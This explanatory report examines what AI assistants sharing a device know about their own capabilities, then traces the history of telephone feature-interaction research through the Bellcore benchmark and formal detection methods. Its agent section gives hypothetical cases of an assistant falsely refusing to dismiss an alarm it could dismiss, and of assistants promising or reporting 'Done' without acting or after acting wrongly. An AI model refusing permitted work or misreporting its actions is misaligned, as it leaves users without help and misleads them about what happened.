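# What AI agents that share a device or platform know about their own capabilities

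## What an agent on a shared device has to know about itself

An AI agent is software that acts on requests made in ordinary language. Agents that consumers speak or type to directly are usually called assistants. Phones, speakers and office platforms now often carry several agents from different companies, with different access to the same apps. A user's request has to reach an agent that can carry it out, and the agent that receives it has to be right about whether it can. Either of these can fail even when every agent on the device works as its maker intended.

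Suppose a phone has a clock app and two assistants, A and B. A came with the phone, and Mara, the phone's owner, added B later because she preferred it for email. The clock app lets other software set, list and dismiss alarms. The phone allows A to do all three but allows B only to set them. One morning Mara wakes twenty minutes before her alarm and doesn't want it to wake everyone else. She holds down the side button, which she has assigned to B, and says "stop the alarm".

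B can't do it, though A could, using the same clock app on the same phone. The best B can do is tell her so or pass the request to A. Whether it does either depends on the information it has, which is rather limited.

### Tools, tool lists and routers

Each assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. The model can only write, so to stop an alarm the agent needs a tool, which is a function outside the model that it can call. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. The model gets a description of the tool beforehand but never receives the code behind it.

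So a model learns about its tools mainly by reading descriptions of them. An agent's tool list contains the names and descriptions of the tools it has at that moment, and the software around the model places this list before the user's words. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message, the opening text that the user normally doesn't write, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the wording that introduces such a list: "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". The definitions follow, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. A's list would have three clock entries, while B's would have one, perhaps a line about setting an alarm for a given time, which would be the only information B is given about the clock app.

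Training is the other source. Anthropic deliberately trains its models on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and they call those tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. Models presumably also learn from reading about phone assistants, which stop alarms all the time. A model therefore starts on a phone with expectations about what assistants like it can usually do, and these don't change when the phone withholds a tool. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that asking models about their own behaviour predicted it no better than asking them about AI assistants in general. The paper tested conduct, such as whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, so the result applies to alarms only by analogy. But where the tool list leaves a gap, B's model has little to fill it with except a general picture of assistants.

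The last piece is the router, the component that decides which agent or tool receives a request. On Mara's phone, the router is a setting that sends side-button requests to B. A router can also be a rule (anything containing the word "alarm" goes to A) or a language model. *TCAndon-Router* (2026) uses a language model. Its input combines a routing instruction, the user's request and every agent's description of itself, and the model picks one or more agents. Such a router has no information about A and B beyond their descriptions. If B's maker wrote "manages your alarms" for a tool that only sets them, Mara's request may well go to B again. The router may also lack descriptions of some agents that could help. *AgentGate* (2026) treats the local registry of agents as possibly incomplete.

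### What the agent has to get right

Capability self-knowledge is how well an agent's statements and decisions about what it can do match what it can do in its current setting. "Knowledge" here does not imply awareness. B, which can set alarms but not stop them, has this self-knowledge about alarms if it reliably sets them and declines to stop them.

The phrase "in its present setting" matters most here. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) separates the general claim that someone can hit a home run from the specific claim that they can hit one on the next pitch. Its account covers the general kind, and it treats prompts and tool documentation as background conditions outside the model. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't suit Mara, who wants to know whether B can stop this alarm before half past six, because the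 answer depends on those background conditions. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) has more useful terms for her. It distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities, everything it could ever do, from its available affordances, the resources and opportunities that its surroundings give it. The affordances determine which capabilities the system can exercise at the moment.

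For an agent on a shared device this comes down to three questions:

1. Which tools does it hold now?
2. Do they suffice for this request?
3. Who else here could do it?

An agent can often tell which tools it has by reading the list in the text it is given. But the list doesn't always match the tools it can use. OpenAI lets developers hold back rarely used tools until the model searches for them, so a tool may be available without appearing at the start. Developers can also restrict calls to a subset of tools while leaving the full list in place, so the agent may see a tool that it can't call for that request.

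Whether an agent's tools are enough depends on the request as much as on the tools. According to Google's reference for Android developers, dismissing a one-off alarm disables it until someone turns it on again, while dismissing a repeating alarm cancels only the next ring. If Mara says "Stop the alarm" and wants quiet this morning, A's dismiss function is enough. If her alarm repeats and she means that she never wants to hear it again, it isn't, though this isn't clear from the function's name. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls a task infeasible when the capability it needs is unavailable under the current tools and environment. The environment matters because, if Mara had asked B to remind her at noon to change the alarm, B would have needed some way to run at noon. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists four such facts alongside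 the tools: whether the agent can act after its turn ends, whether it can schedule anything, whether it keeps memory between sessions, and whether it can place obligations on other people. The paper observes that developers routinely give the model its tool descriptions but almost never tell it whether it will run again.

The question of who else could do it is mostly about other agents, and an agent alone on a device can ignore it, but B can't. If B has the other two answers right, it can correctly tell Mara that it is unable to stop the alarm, but that doesn't help her stop it. To send her to A, B needs to know that A can stop the alarm, and B's own tool list doesn't include that. B might even tell her that assistants on this phone have no access to alarms, which would be wrong about A even if B's view of itself were perfectly accurate.

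### How it goes wrong

A false refusal occurs when an agent says it cannot do something that it could do. Suppose Mara gives up on the side button and asks A, and A replies that it has no access to her alarms, even though its tool list includes the dismiss function. A vague description or an expectation left over from training could cause this. An extra tool can apparently cause it too. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly identified an anemometer but, after receiving a weather tool, answered the same question by saying it could only provide weather information. If the phone's maker had barred A from touching alarms and A told Mara so, A would be correctly describing a policy, and the refusal would not be false.

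The opposite error is false acceptance, in which an agent promises or starts something that it has no means to finish. B answers "Sure, I'll stop it", but the alarm still rings at half past six. Tang and colleagues point out that a checker with access to the agent's configuration can catch such a promise as soon as it is made, because the configuration already determines whether anything could carry it out. They also describe a related case that doesn't quite fit the definition, because the agent has the means to keep its promise. A says "I'll turn it off" but never calls the dismiss function, so the alarm still wakes Mara's household.

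An agent can falsely report that an action failed when it succeeded, or succeeded when it failed. For example, the clock app turns the alarm off, but the confirmation gets lost and A tells Mara that something went wrong. Or Mara has alarms at 6:30 and 6:45, and A dismisses the later one by mistake, reads a result that amounts to "success", and tells her the alarm is off. The model sees only what the tool returns, so its report can't be much more accurate than that result. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which separately built tool servers offer their tools to an agent, lets a tool mark its result as an error. This helps with failures the tool can detect, but the tool can't detect that A chose the wrong alarm if the dismissal itself worked. An agent can also make a false report without any result, by saying "Done" when it hasn't called a tool.

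Misrouting means sending a request to the wrong agent or tool. On Mara's phone, this happened before B produced any output. It can happen within one agent too, for example if A also has a function for stopping kitchen timers and picks that instead.

Mara would find it hard to tell these faults apart. "I can't stop alarms" is a false refusal if A says it but true if B does, and she may not have noticed which of them answered. A record of the conversation isn't enough to identify the fault either. That requires the tool list as it stood at ten past six and the route the request took. One fault can also make another more likely. If B's self-description overstates its abilities, it can draw a request to B, and if B's model was given the same overstatement, B is more likely to accept.

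### Why sharing makes it harder

If B were the only assistant on a phone designed by B's maker, the maker could work out what B can do, write it down and test it. Things would still go wrong, but the maker would control both the description and the facts it describes. On a shared phone, other people control several of those facts.

An agent on a shared device has to know what it is permitted to do. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an Android app needs a permission to discover and call other apps' functions, and the system grants it only to authorised system assistants. Two equally good assistants on the same phone can therefore differ in whether they can call the clock app's functions. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list of tools a server offers may also depend on the caller's authorisation, and it may change over time or be empty.

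What A can do also depends on what else is on the device. Say Mara installs a second clock app for her running schedule, and A has no access to it. The statement "A can dismiss your alarms", which was true before, now holds for only some of her alarms, even though A's software, model and tool list haven't changed. If A does get access to the new app, the tools' names may cause a different problem. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so A could end up with two tools called "dismiss_alarm", and the software that collects them has to distinguish between them.

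What an agent can do also depends on how a request reaches it, and this is probably the easiest dependency to overlook. Suppose the phone gives A the clock functions when Mara wakes it by voice, but withholds them when another agent forwards a request, as a precaution against meddling agents. B has learned that A can stop alarms, so it hands the request over, but A can't stop the alarm because the request came from another agent. A's description of itself and B's belief about A were both correct under the conditions in which somebody checked them.

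What these cases have in common is that "the agent can do this" is an incomplete statement. It is true or false of an agent, a request and a setting taken together, where the setting includes the permissions, the other software and the path:

can(agent, request, setting)

A maker who tests an agent in isolation learns only whether the agent's description of itself is true in that setting. The owner's phone is a different setting, where the same description can be false even though the agent hasn't changed. The phone could rebuild each agent's tool list for every request, which would fix out-of-date entries. But this wouldn't change the expectations the agents formed in training, and agent B would still have no information about agent A unless somebody decided to give rival assistants descriptions of each other.

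Telephone engineers faced a simpler form of the same problem, called feature interaction, in which one optional function on a line changes how another behaves. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives the example of Bob, who can add a third person to a call when he dials from his phone but not when he starts the call from a web page, even though he is talking to the same person on the same telephone. No language model is involved, and engineers could write down exactly what each feature was supposed to do, so they could work out where two features would conflict.

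## Telephone features that changed one another, 1980s to 1993

Optional telephone features became practical when computers began to run the exchanges. In 1965 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, put its No. 1 Electronic Switching System into commercial service. A stored program controlled the connections, so engineers could add a service by changing the program. J. J. Yostpille presented the new services in the June 1965 Bell Laboratories Record. They came to include call forwarding, three-way calling, speed calling and call waiting, which alerts someone on the phone to a second call. *1A Voice Storage System* (1982) describes call waiting as the most popular of these. By then, the No. 1 and a faster successor served nearly half of the Bell System's subscriber lines, according to *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982).

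A feature is an optional function added to a base service, here the ordinary call between two telephones. A line with two features is a composition, B ⊕ F1 ⊕ F2, where B is the basic call and ⊕ is whatever rule combines the parts. This is appealing because an engineer can change the system by writing a new feature and leaving the old ones alone. But as Bredereke points out in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, this description makes each feature explicit and leaves the interactions implicit in the ⊕.

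In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) test for an interaction by checking whether feature f behaves differently when feature g is present. Testing f alone covers only half of that comparison, but developers usually built and tested features in isolation, and different developers added them at different times, according to *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002). Telephone features were especially likely to conflict because they all altered the same live call, and customers had to control them all with twelve buttons and a hook switch.

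Testing every combination by hand wasn't realistic either. The first set of features in the international standard for the "intelligent network", a scheme for adding services to existing exchanges, had 38 entries. Those make 703 pairs and 8,436 groups of three, not counting the combinations that arise when people on a call have different features. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, looked at eight familiar features and found that 20 of the 28 possible pairs had interactions that engineers had already specified, 37 interactions in all. These weren't necessarily faults, and eight popular features are a small sample. Still, a designer who assumed that two features were independent would usually have been wrong.

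### How the problem got its name

According to *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999), the phrase "feature interaction" seems to date from 1983. The paper traces it to a comprehensive set of feature descriptions from Bellcore, the research company that the regional telephone companies shared after the breakup of AT&T. In 1989 Bowen and colleagues at Bellcore made one of the first attempts to define the problem generally and give software engineers a framework for managing it.

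The alternative was to work out interactions case by case. A Bell Labs paper from the same year, *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), describes how a designer can take a new feature and decide how it should logically interact with each existing one. Its example is automatic callback, which waits for a busy line to become free and then connects the call. The caller can't use it if the busy person has call waiting, unless another caller is already waiting. This is a good rule, but finding it requires a designer who understands the new feature and has a full list of the old ones.

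The intelligent network made such a list harder to obtain, because it was meant to let several competing suppliers add features quickly. *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) notes that outside developers were unlikely to know the base system and its existing features well. Telephone companies were affected too. *Feature interaction analysis in the Advanced Intelligent Network* (McConnell, Nilson and Silverstein, 1993) called the analysis of interactions a major obstacle to introducing new services rapidly.

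### The 1993 benchmark

*A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, March 1993) is a collection of examples that anyone could use to check how much of the feature-interaction problem a proposed solution covered. A version printed in 1994, which later researchers used to test their methods, has 22 numbered examples. It sorts them by how many users and network components they involve, and also by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution.

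The twelve causes of feature interactions fall into three groups. Some interactions happen because one feature breaks an assumption that another depends on. Others come from the limits of telephones and exchanges, and the rest come from difficulties that any system spread over many computers would have. Au and Atlee and Bredereke, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, describe many of the examples in detail. Several examples fit more than one cause, so the pairings here are illustrations, not the benchmark's own classification.

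| Group | Cause | A telephone case from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Violated assumptions | Naming | Call waiting belongs to a phone number but checks whether a line is busy. X and Y share a line, and only X has call waiting. If someone calls X while Y is talking, should a tone interrupt Y? |
| | Availability of data | One feature displays the caller's number. The caller has an unlisted number, which the network must not reveal. |
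| | Administrative domain | A hotel's outside billing firm has no access to the status of calls, so it charges by a timer. Guests can pay for calls that rang for a long time without an answer. |
| | Call control | To add a third person, a caller must put the other party on hold, but nobody can put a 911 emergency operator on hold. |
| | Signalling protocol | Automatic callback needs a busy signal to start. Call waiting at the other end prevents that signal. |
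| Limits of the network | Few signals from the customer's phone | The # key starts a new call on a calling card, but it is also part of logging in to voicemail. |
| | Limited communication between components | An exchange may allow one database query per call. If call screening uses it, none remains to turn a pizza chain's general number into that of the local shop. |
| Distributed systems | Contested resources | Three-way calling and call waiting each need a bridge, the equipment that supports a second call, and each line has only one. |
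| | Personal copies of a feature | A and B have each used call waiting to put the other on hold. When B hangs up on a third person, B's copy requires the phone to ring again, while A's copy counts B as gone. |
| | Timing | A's callback and B's return-call feature dial each other at the same moment and both find the line busy. |
| | Features in several places | Screening acts at the caller's end and forwarding at the other end, so a forwarded call can get past the screen. |
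| | Operations that stop halfway | A long-distance call has at least three segments. Should the customer pay for those that connected if the call never got through? |

The shortage of signals is the easiest of these to understand from a customer's point of view. According to Griffeth, a "flash", or brief press of the hook, could mean "give me a dial tone", "add this person", "switch to the other call" or "drop the last person". Suppose A flashes to start a three-way call just after a new call has reached the exchange but before A hears the call-waiting tone. A expects a dial tone but is connected to the new caller. Bredereke observes that a precedence rule, such as giving call waiting priority, can settle what the flash means, but A will be just as surprised.

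Zave lists eight common causes, and some match the benchmark's, including contested resources, signals with more than one meaning and assumptions about technology that later changes. She also includes protocols that designers meant for two parties but customers use for more. Several of her causes have little to do with equipment. People on a call may use their features to pursue conflicting goals, as when one pays to see callers' numbers and another pays to hide hers. A single condition may have several reasonable treatments. For example, call waiting and call forwarding can both respond to a second call on a busy line. One feature may also be a deliberate exception to a more general one.

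Better networks don't remove causes like these. Zave expected internet telephony to ease only the problem of overloaded signals. In support of her view, Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill went through the benchmark for TINA, a radically new telephone architecture, and found that forwarding loops, colliding callbacks and the conflict over callers' numbers were all still possible. By the same reasoning, letting rival assistants on a phone exchange full descriptions of their tools would fix some of their faults but wouldn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

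### A calls B and reaches C

The best-known case involves three people. A subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to the numbers on a list, and C is on A's list. B subscribes to call forwarding when busy and has chosen C to take the forwarded calls. Calder and colleagues use the case to show how interactions become harder to find when the features belong to different people. It goes like this:

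1. A dials B's number.
2. A's screening feature compares the dialled number with the list. B isn't on the list, so the call goes ahead.
3. B is already on the phone, so B's forwarding feature sends the call on to C.
4. C answers, and A is now talking to someone whose number the screening should have blocked.

Both features worked as designed. Screening checked only the number that A dialled, and forwarding sent B's incoming call where B wanted it. The screening feature's designers had relied on the dialled number also being the number reached, which is true without forwarding. If the exchange refuses to connect A to C, A's screening works but B's forwarding fails.

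Au and Atlee describe a version that needs only two numbers. A forwards A's own line to a forbidden number, X, and then dials A. The screening feature checks A's number, which isn't on the list, and the call goes through to X. A teenager could use this to get around a parent's screening.

A's exchange can't always check the final number, because forwarding may happen in another exchange after A's exchange has finished its check. That other exchange would need A's list or some way to consult it, and the engineers would also have to agree on what "the called party" means. In the reverse case, they would have to agree on what "the caller" means. Suppose C blocks calls from A, and A calls B, who forwards to C. In one of Zave's examples, the forwarding feature replaces A's address with B's, on the grounds that B is responsible for that leg of the call, so C's blocking feature receives nothing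 that identifies A. If C misses the call and later tries to return it, the return call goes to B's number and is forwarded back to C.

A wanted screening to guarantee that no call from this line would reach C, but it could guarantee only that nobody on this line would dial C directly. Makers testing screening without other features would find no difference between the two guarantees.

### When a feature is wrong about the call

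Several of Zave's other cases bear more directly on what an agent knows about its own abilities. In one, Bob subscribes to three-way calling but can't add a third person to a call he starts from the web. Zave doesn't explain the mechanism, but click-to-dial services commonly ring the user's own phone and then the other person's, so Bob's exchange may well treat the call as one he received. He would probably discover the limitation only by trying to add someone.

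In another case, a conference server mistakes an automated message for a person. Alice asks the server to call her personal number so that she can join a telephone conference. That number has a Find Me feature, which plays the message "please wait while I locate Alice for you" while it tries to reach her. The server treats any answered call as a person on the line, so it asks for a PIN. Nobody enters one, the request times out and the server disconnects before Alice can pick up. Each feature would have worked with a human on the other end. In the terms used for agents, the server acted on a false report, because the call had connected but not to Alice.

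A person can make the opposite error. Carol has an internet telephone that generates its own ringing and busy tones. During a call from Bob, she uses three-way calling to dial Alice and expects to hear Alice's phone ringing. But some component discards the progress signal as an error, because it either arrives after a conversation has begun or travels in the "wrong" direction. Carol hears nothing, concludes that three-way calling is broken and gives up, although the attempt was working.

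Carol's mistake is reasonable, and the benchmark contains similar ones. Bredereke found 12 situations, in 8 of the 22 examples, where the system's behaviour differed from the user's picture of it. In seven, the user had incorrect knowledge of how the system worked. In four, the user overlooked a relevant feature when planning what to do, and in the last, the user failed to observe something. Even Griffeth, who worked on these problems at Bellcore, was surprised to realise that her own phone could ring for three different reasons. One common reason in her house was that somebody had hung up on voicemail too briefly. The exchange treated this as a flash and put voicemail on hold, then rang back after the next call, and whoever answered heard the voicemail menu.

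A request can also go wrong after it reaches the right place. In Zave's example, Alice calls a company's sales group, and the group's feature picks Bob, a representative on duty. His mobile phone is off, so his personal voicemail offers to take a message. That would be sensible for a call to Bob himself, but Alice wanted a salesperson, and another one might have been free. Zave would prefer the sales-group feature to take over again and find somebody else. The call is misrouted, even though choosing Bob was reasonable, because his voicemail handles it as a personal call instead of a call to the sales group.

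In the forwarding loop, two routing rules that would each deliver a call on their own prevent it from arriving when they are combined. An office offers a mobility service that sends each worker's calls to wherever the worker is. To use it, Alice has her office number forwarded to the service, which looks up her location and forwards each call there. This works while she is at home or travelling. But when her location is recorded as her office, the service forwards the call to her office number, which forwards it back to the service, and so on. A test that only tried other locations would have missed this failure.

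### Interactions that people want

Zave complains that most research on feature interaction assumes all interactions are bad, when some are the reason for having the features at all. She describes a doctor who calls patients from home using a feature that protects his privacy by showing his professional number instead of his home number. If a patient calls back after he has gone out, the call goes to the professional number, where his Find Me feature can locate him. Neither feature alone would let the patient return the call and reach him while keeping his home number private.

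Engineers also create interactions deliberately. Suppose a line has two features for handling busy periods, B1 and B2, with enabling conditions E1 and E2, and the exchange applies only the enabled feature with the highest priority. If both conditions hold and B2 ranks higher, B1 does nothing, although its description requires it to act. This is an interaction by Au and Atlee's test. The priority rule lets engineers add new features without changing the old ones. Without it, whoever added B2 would have had to change B1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2".

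Sometimes nobody can tell from the features alone whether an interaction is wanted. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is working at Carol's phone, a call to Alice should ring there. But if Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is his secretary, the call should not go to Carol, because Alice is at Bob's desk. The forwarding settings are identical in both situations, and an exchange that stores only the numbers has no record of why Alice and Bob chose them.

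In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (August 1993), Cameron and Velthuijsen divided the existing approaches into avoidance, detection and resolution, and judged them all partial solutions. A method that only detected interactions would flag both the doctor's return calls and Alice's forwarding loop. To tell the two apart, engineers needed a statement of what each feature was supposed to achieve, precise enough to check against the behaviour of all the features combined.

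## Specifying features formally and finding conflicts before release, 1992 to 2003

Engineers call such a statement a property. It sets down what a feature must always do, and with one property for each feature, the question of whether two features get along becomes something a computer can check. Suppose feature F1, running on the basic telephone service, satisfies property φ1, which logicians write as F1 ⊨ φ1, and suppose F2 ⊨ φ2 as well. The test in the 2002 review by Calder and colleagues is whether the combination satisfies both:

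F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2 ?

Here ∧ means "and". If the answer is no, the features interact.

This test is narrower than Au and Atlee's, which counts any change in a feature's behaviour. The doctor's return calls pass this test because neither of his features has broken its property. What counts as a fault therefore depends on how φ1 and φ2 are written. Only those two properties are specific to telephones, so the test also makes sense for two assistants on one speaker.

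### A second call on a busy line

One of the simplest conflicts involves only one subscriber. Line b has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, which forwards calls to c. Line a calls b while b is on another call. A small state machine shows where the features differ by listing the states of b's line and the effect of each event in each state.

| State of b's line | Event | Basic service | With call waiting | With forwarding on busy |
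|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | a calls b | b's phone rings; the line becomes Ringing | same | same |
| Ringing | b answers | the line becomes Talking | same | same |
| Talking | b hangs up | the line becomes Idle | same | same |
| Talking | a calls b | a hears a busy tone | b hears a tone and a's call waits | a's call goes to c |

Each feature changes only the last row, but in a different way. The property for call waiting is that whenever a requests a call to b and b is busy, the request stays open until the exchange puts the call in waiting at b, unless a hangs up first. For forwarding, the request stays open until the exchange sends the call to c, again unless a hangs up first.

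Linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what happens over an endless sequence of moments, can express this exactly. Felty and Namjoshi (2000), in *Feature Specification and Automatic Conflict Detection*, used it to specify ten features from Bellcore's standards. These formulas follow the pattern of theirs but leave out some conditions, such as a limit on how often a call may already have changed destination:

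φCW = G((req ∧ busy) ⇒ (req U (wait ∨ quit)))

φCF = G((req ∧ busy) ⇒ (req U (fwd ∨ quit)))

The short words stand for statements that are true or false at each moment:

- req: a has an open request for a call to b.
- busy: b's line is in the Talking state.
- wait: a's call is waiting at b.
- fwd: a's call has gone to c.
- quit: a hangs up.

The remaining symbols connect them:

- G(p), "always": p holds now and at every later moment.
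- p ⇒ q: if p holds, so does q.
- p ∨ q: at least one of p and q holds.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

Each feature can satisfy its own property on a line without the other. To show that they can't both do so on the same line, we need two facts about telephone exchanges. With ¬ for "not", they are:

G(¬(req ∧ (wait ∨ fwd)))

G(¬(wait ∧ fwd))

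The first means that a request is no longer open once the call is waiting or has gone to c. The second means that a call can't both be waiting and have gone to c.

Now a calls while b is talking, and a stays on the line. By φCW, the call must at some point be waiting, and the request must stay open until then. By φCF, the call must at some point have gone to c, and the request must stay open until then too. If the waiting comes first, the request must still be open at that moment because the call hasn't been forwarded yet, and the first fact rules this out. The first fact also rules out forwarding first, for the same reason, and the second fact rules out both happening at once. So once a's call reaches the busy line, the exchange cannot satisfy both properties.

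The assumption that a stays on the line is easy to miss. Felty and Namjoshi began with a simpler definition, in which two features conflict if no behaviour of the system satisfies both properties. That definition misses the conflict here, because both properties hold on a line that nobody calls while it is busy. Requiring such calls to arrive isn't enough, because without the facts about exchanges, a call could wait at b and then go to c. Even with those facts, both properties hold if a always gives up in time. Their final definition deals with all three cases by saying that two features conflict if the rules of the telephone system let both become active together again and again, but every such behaviour breaks a property unless an exception, such as a hang-up, occurs.

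The customer's experience depends on ⊕. If the exchange applies call waiting first, forwarding fails its property, and if it applies forwarding first, call waiting fails its own. If nothing fixes the order, either can happen. The logic doesn't determine which expectation the designer should give up. The designer could, for example, let forwarding act only when another call is already waiting, and rewrite φCF to match.

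### Properties, behaviour or both

A series of international workshops on feature interaction began in 1992, and by 2002 Calder and colleagues could list about thirty formal approaches. They grouped these approaches by whether the engineer has to write down only the properties, only the behaviour, or both.

Felty and Namjoshi needed only the properties and about 45 general rules of the kind used above. Their tool took two features at a time and compared each property of one with each property of the other. In their results table, 27 of the 45 pairs of features had at least one conflict. For call waiting and forwarding on busy, four of the 48 possible pairs of properties conflicted. Rejecting anonymous calls can also conflict with forwarding on busy. If an anonymous caller reaches a busy line, the caller should hear a recorded refusal under the first feature, but the call should go to another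 number under the second. Felty and Namjoshi would give the refusal precedence.

This approach is attractive because a contradiction between requirements doesn't depend on how engineers build the exchange. The tool found most of the interactions mentioned in the standards, and some new ones. A conflict it finds is definite, given the rules, but a result of "no conflict" is less reliable because a rule may be missing or the check may have included too few telephones for the conflict to appear.

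When the engineer specifies only behaviour, each feature is described as a state machine, and a program looks for general signs of trouble when the features are combined. One is deadlock, in which every part waits for another and none can proceed. Another is nondeterminism, in which the same event in the same state can have different results. For example, a second call might either wait or go to c. A state may also become unreachable. For example, a forwarding loop can stop a call from ever reaching the states in which a phone rings and somebody answers.

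This approach doesn't require anyone to specify what the features are for, so it may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted, as Calder and colleagues suggest. But it can miss a combination of features that runs smoothly and still does the wrong thing. For example, when A's call to B reaches C despite A's screening list, the call connects normally and the line shows no sign of a fault.

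Finding that fault requires a description of the system's behaviour and a property it should satisfy, and the usual way to compare the two is model checking. A model checker starts from the system's initial state and follows every possible event to every state it can lead to, until no new states appear. If a path breaks the property, the program prints it, showing the engineer which sequence of calls causes the problem. If the search finishes without finding such a path, the property holds for every behaviour of the model. This establishes far more than ordinary testing can, but only for the properties someone thought to write, and few of the approaches in the 2002 review could finish the search.

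### A trial on the Bellcore benchmark

Au and Atlee tried a mostly behaviour-only method on the benchmark in 1997. They stacked the features on each end of a call by priority, with the basic call at the bottom. A signal enters at the top, and each feature can pass it down, alter it or absorb it. A feature can change state only if the features above it allow the change. Their program built every reachable state of the combination and checked each for an interaction. For instance, when call waiting blocks the basic call from entering the state that sends a busy signal, the program reports both the blocked change and the missing signal that automatic callback needed.

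They could specify 15 of the benchmark's 19 features but only one of its six services, the ordinary telephone call. By their count, the 22 examples contain 23 interactions, and the program detected 11. Of those 11, six involved one feature taking control from another, three made states unreachable, one altered data (a caller's number), and one was the shortage of bridges.

Au and Atlee hoped to detect four more interactions once they had finished a check on assertions, which are statements that a feature relies on and are close to what this report calls properties. All four involve originating call screening, and one is the best-known interaction in the field, the call from A that reaches C. The finished part of the program couldn't detect any of the four.

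Seven of the remaining eight involved features or services that the notation couldn't express. For example, starting another card call with # sends an active call back to the stage of collecting digits, and the state machine for the basic call has no such step. The eighth, the collision between one person's callback and the other's return call, depends on timing, and the model had no clock. Without a clock, the program also explored unrealistic behaviour, because any number of things could happen between a hang-up and the end of a short timeout.

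Au and Atlee were pleasantly surprised to detect so many interactions, but they doubted that specifying the missing services would reveal many of the rest. They were also looking for known interactions, so detecting 11 out of 23 is weak evidence of how the program would do with two features that nobody had yet combined.

### The detection contests

The first contest in detecting feature interactions accompanied the 1998 workshop. Six entrants had five months to find the interactions among ten features, then about two weeks to add two more features, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They all received the same diagrams of the messages that pass between telephones, exchange and billing system, while the committee had its own list of the interactions it considered valid.

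The winning entry relied mainly on testing. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes a simulated network of four users, with one or two features under test at a time. A program called Lutess generated random but physically possible actions, so nobody hung up twice without lifting the handset in between. A second program checked for violated properties. For each of 78 configurations, the team ran 10 to 20 sequences of 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

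Lutess reported 83 interactions. About three-quarters of them were on the committee's list, and 14, or roughly one in six, were false alarms. These figures leave a few of the 83 unexplained. The tool missed 19 interactions that it should have found, so it found somewhat more than three-quarters of the list.

The errors came mainly from the properties, and more random calls wouldn't have fixed them. One contest feature, Teen Line, restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should not pay for any calls in those hours. When call forwarding passed on an incoming call and charged the subscriber for it, Lutess reported a violation, but the committee had never intended such a rule. Lutess also missed interactions that depended on what ended a call, because the descriptions didn't specify this and the team wrote no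 property about it. Hanging up ends a call under most features, but under call waiting it may only be a step towards reaching the other caller.

The choice of ⊕ also affected which conflicts the team found. Suppose A has call forwarding and a display of callers' numbers, and forwards calls to B, who also has the display. When somebody calls A, the number appears on A's phone, where nobody needs it, and not on B's. When forwarding had priority over the display, forwarding's blank output for A's screen hid the first fault. The team then tried a version without priorities, in which two different messages produced an undefined one, and found more interactions. An engineer who sets priorities before looking for conflicts may hide some of them without deciding how to resolve them.

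du Bousquet also ran a model checker, Lesar, on 12 pairs of features. It ran out of time or memory on four of them. Lutess had found 12 interactions among these pairs, and Lesar confirmed six, with the other six all in the four pairs it couldn't handle. On the simplest pairs, though, Lesar could prove that a property held whichever users had the features, while Lutess needed somebody to choose the subscribers beforehand and could never show that an interaction was absent.

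The Second Feature Interaction Contest, held with the 2000 workshop, kept the two-stage design. Entrants received ten features in August 1999 and two more at the end of January, with two weeks to find the additional interactions. The two late features were call transfer and group ringing, in which three phones ring and the first to answer gets the call. The organisers were still correcting their own specifications during the contest. They hoped for a catalogue of interactions and encouraged entrants to look at three features together. They judged tools by how many of the features each could express and how many valid interactions it found. Neither criterion penalised false alarms, although an engineer has to investigate every one. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) report several submissions in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)*, and Calder and colleagues credit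 the two contests with uncovering unexpected interactions.

### Too many states

Lesar's failures are an example of state explosion. If one telephone can be in ten states, four telephones can be in 10,000 combinations of states, and features multiply this further. This growth happens even when the features don't affect each other. In one of Au and Atlee's tests, a call involving three-way calling had 200 transitions between states, and a similar call with call waiting had 1,000. When one user had three-way calling and another had call waiting, there were more than 5,000 transitions, largely because either user could act at almost any point in the other's activity.

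Most solutions to this problem try to avoid examining situations that differ only in unimportant ways. Partial-order methods, which Au and Atlee considered adding, can check two events in just one order if the events don't affect each other. Symmetry reduction relies on telephones being largely interchangeable, so a result about a calling b can cover c calling d. One can also replace a model with a smaller one that matches it step for step, a relation called bisimulation. Calder and Miller, in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, combined symmetry and bisimulation with minimised models and automatic scripts, and reported a more extensive analysis than others in the field.

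The du Bousquet team instead used a language in which every part of the system reacts at the same tick of a clock, which removes the different orderings. That helped, but evidently not enough for Lesar, which still failed on four pairs after the team cut the simulation from four users to three.

### Pairs, subsets and filters

State explosion makes each check computationally demanding, and the number of checks grows with the number of features. Among n features, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more that could interact.

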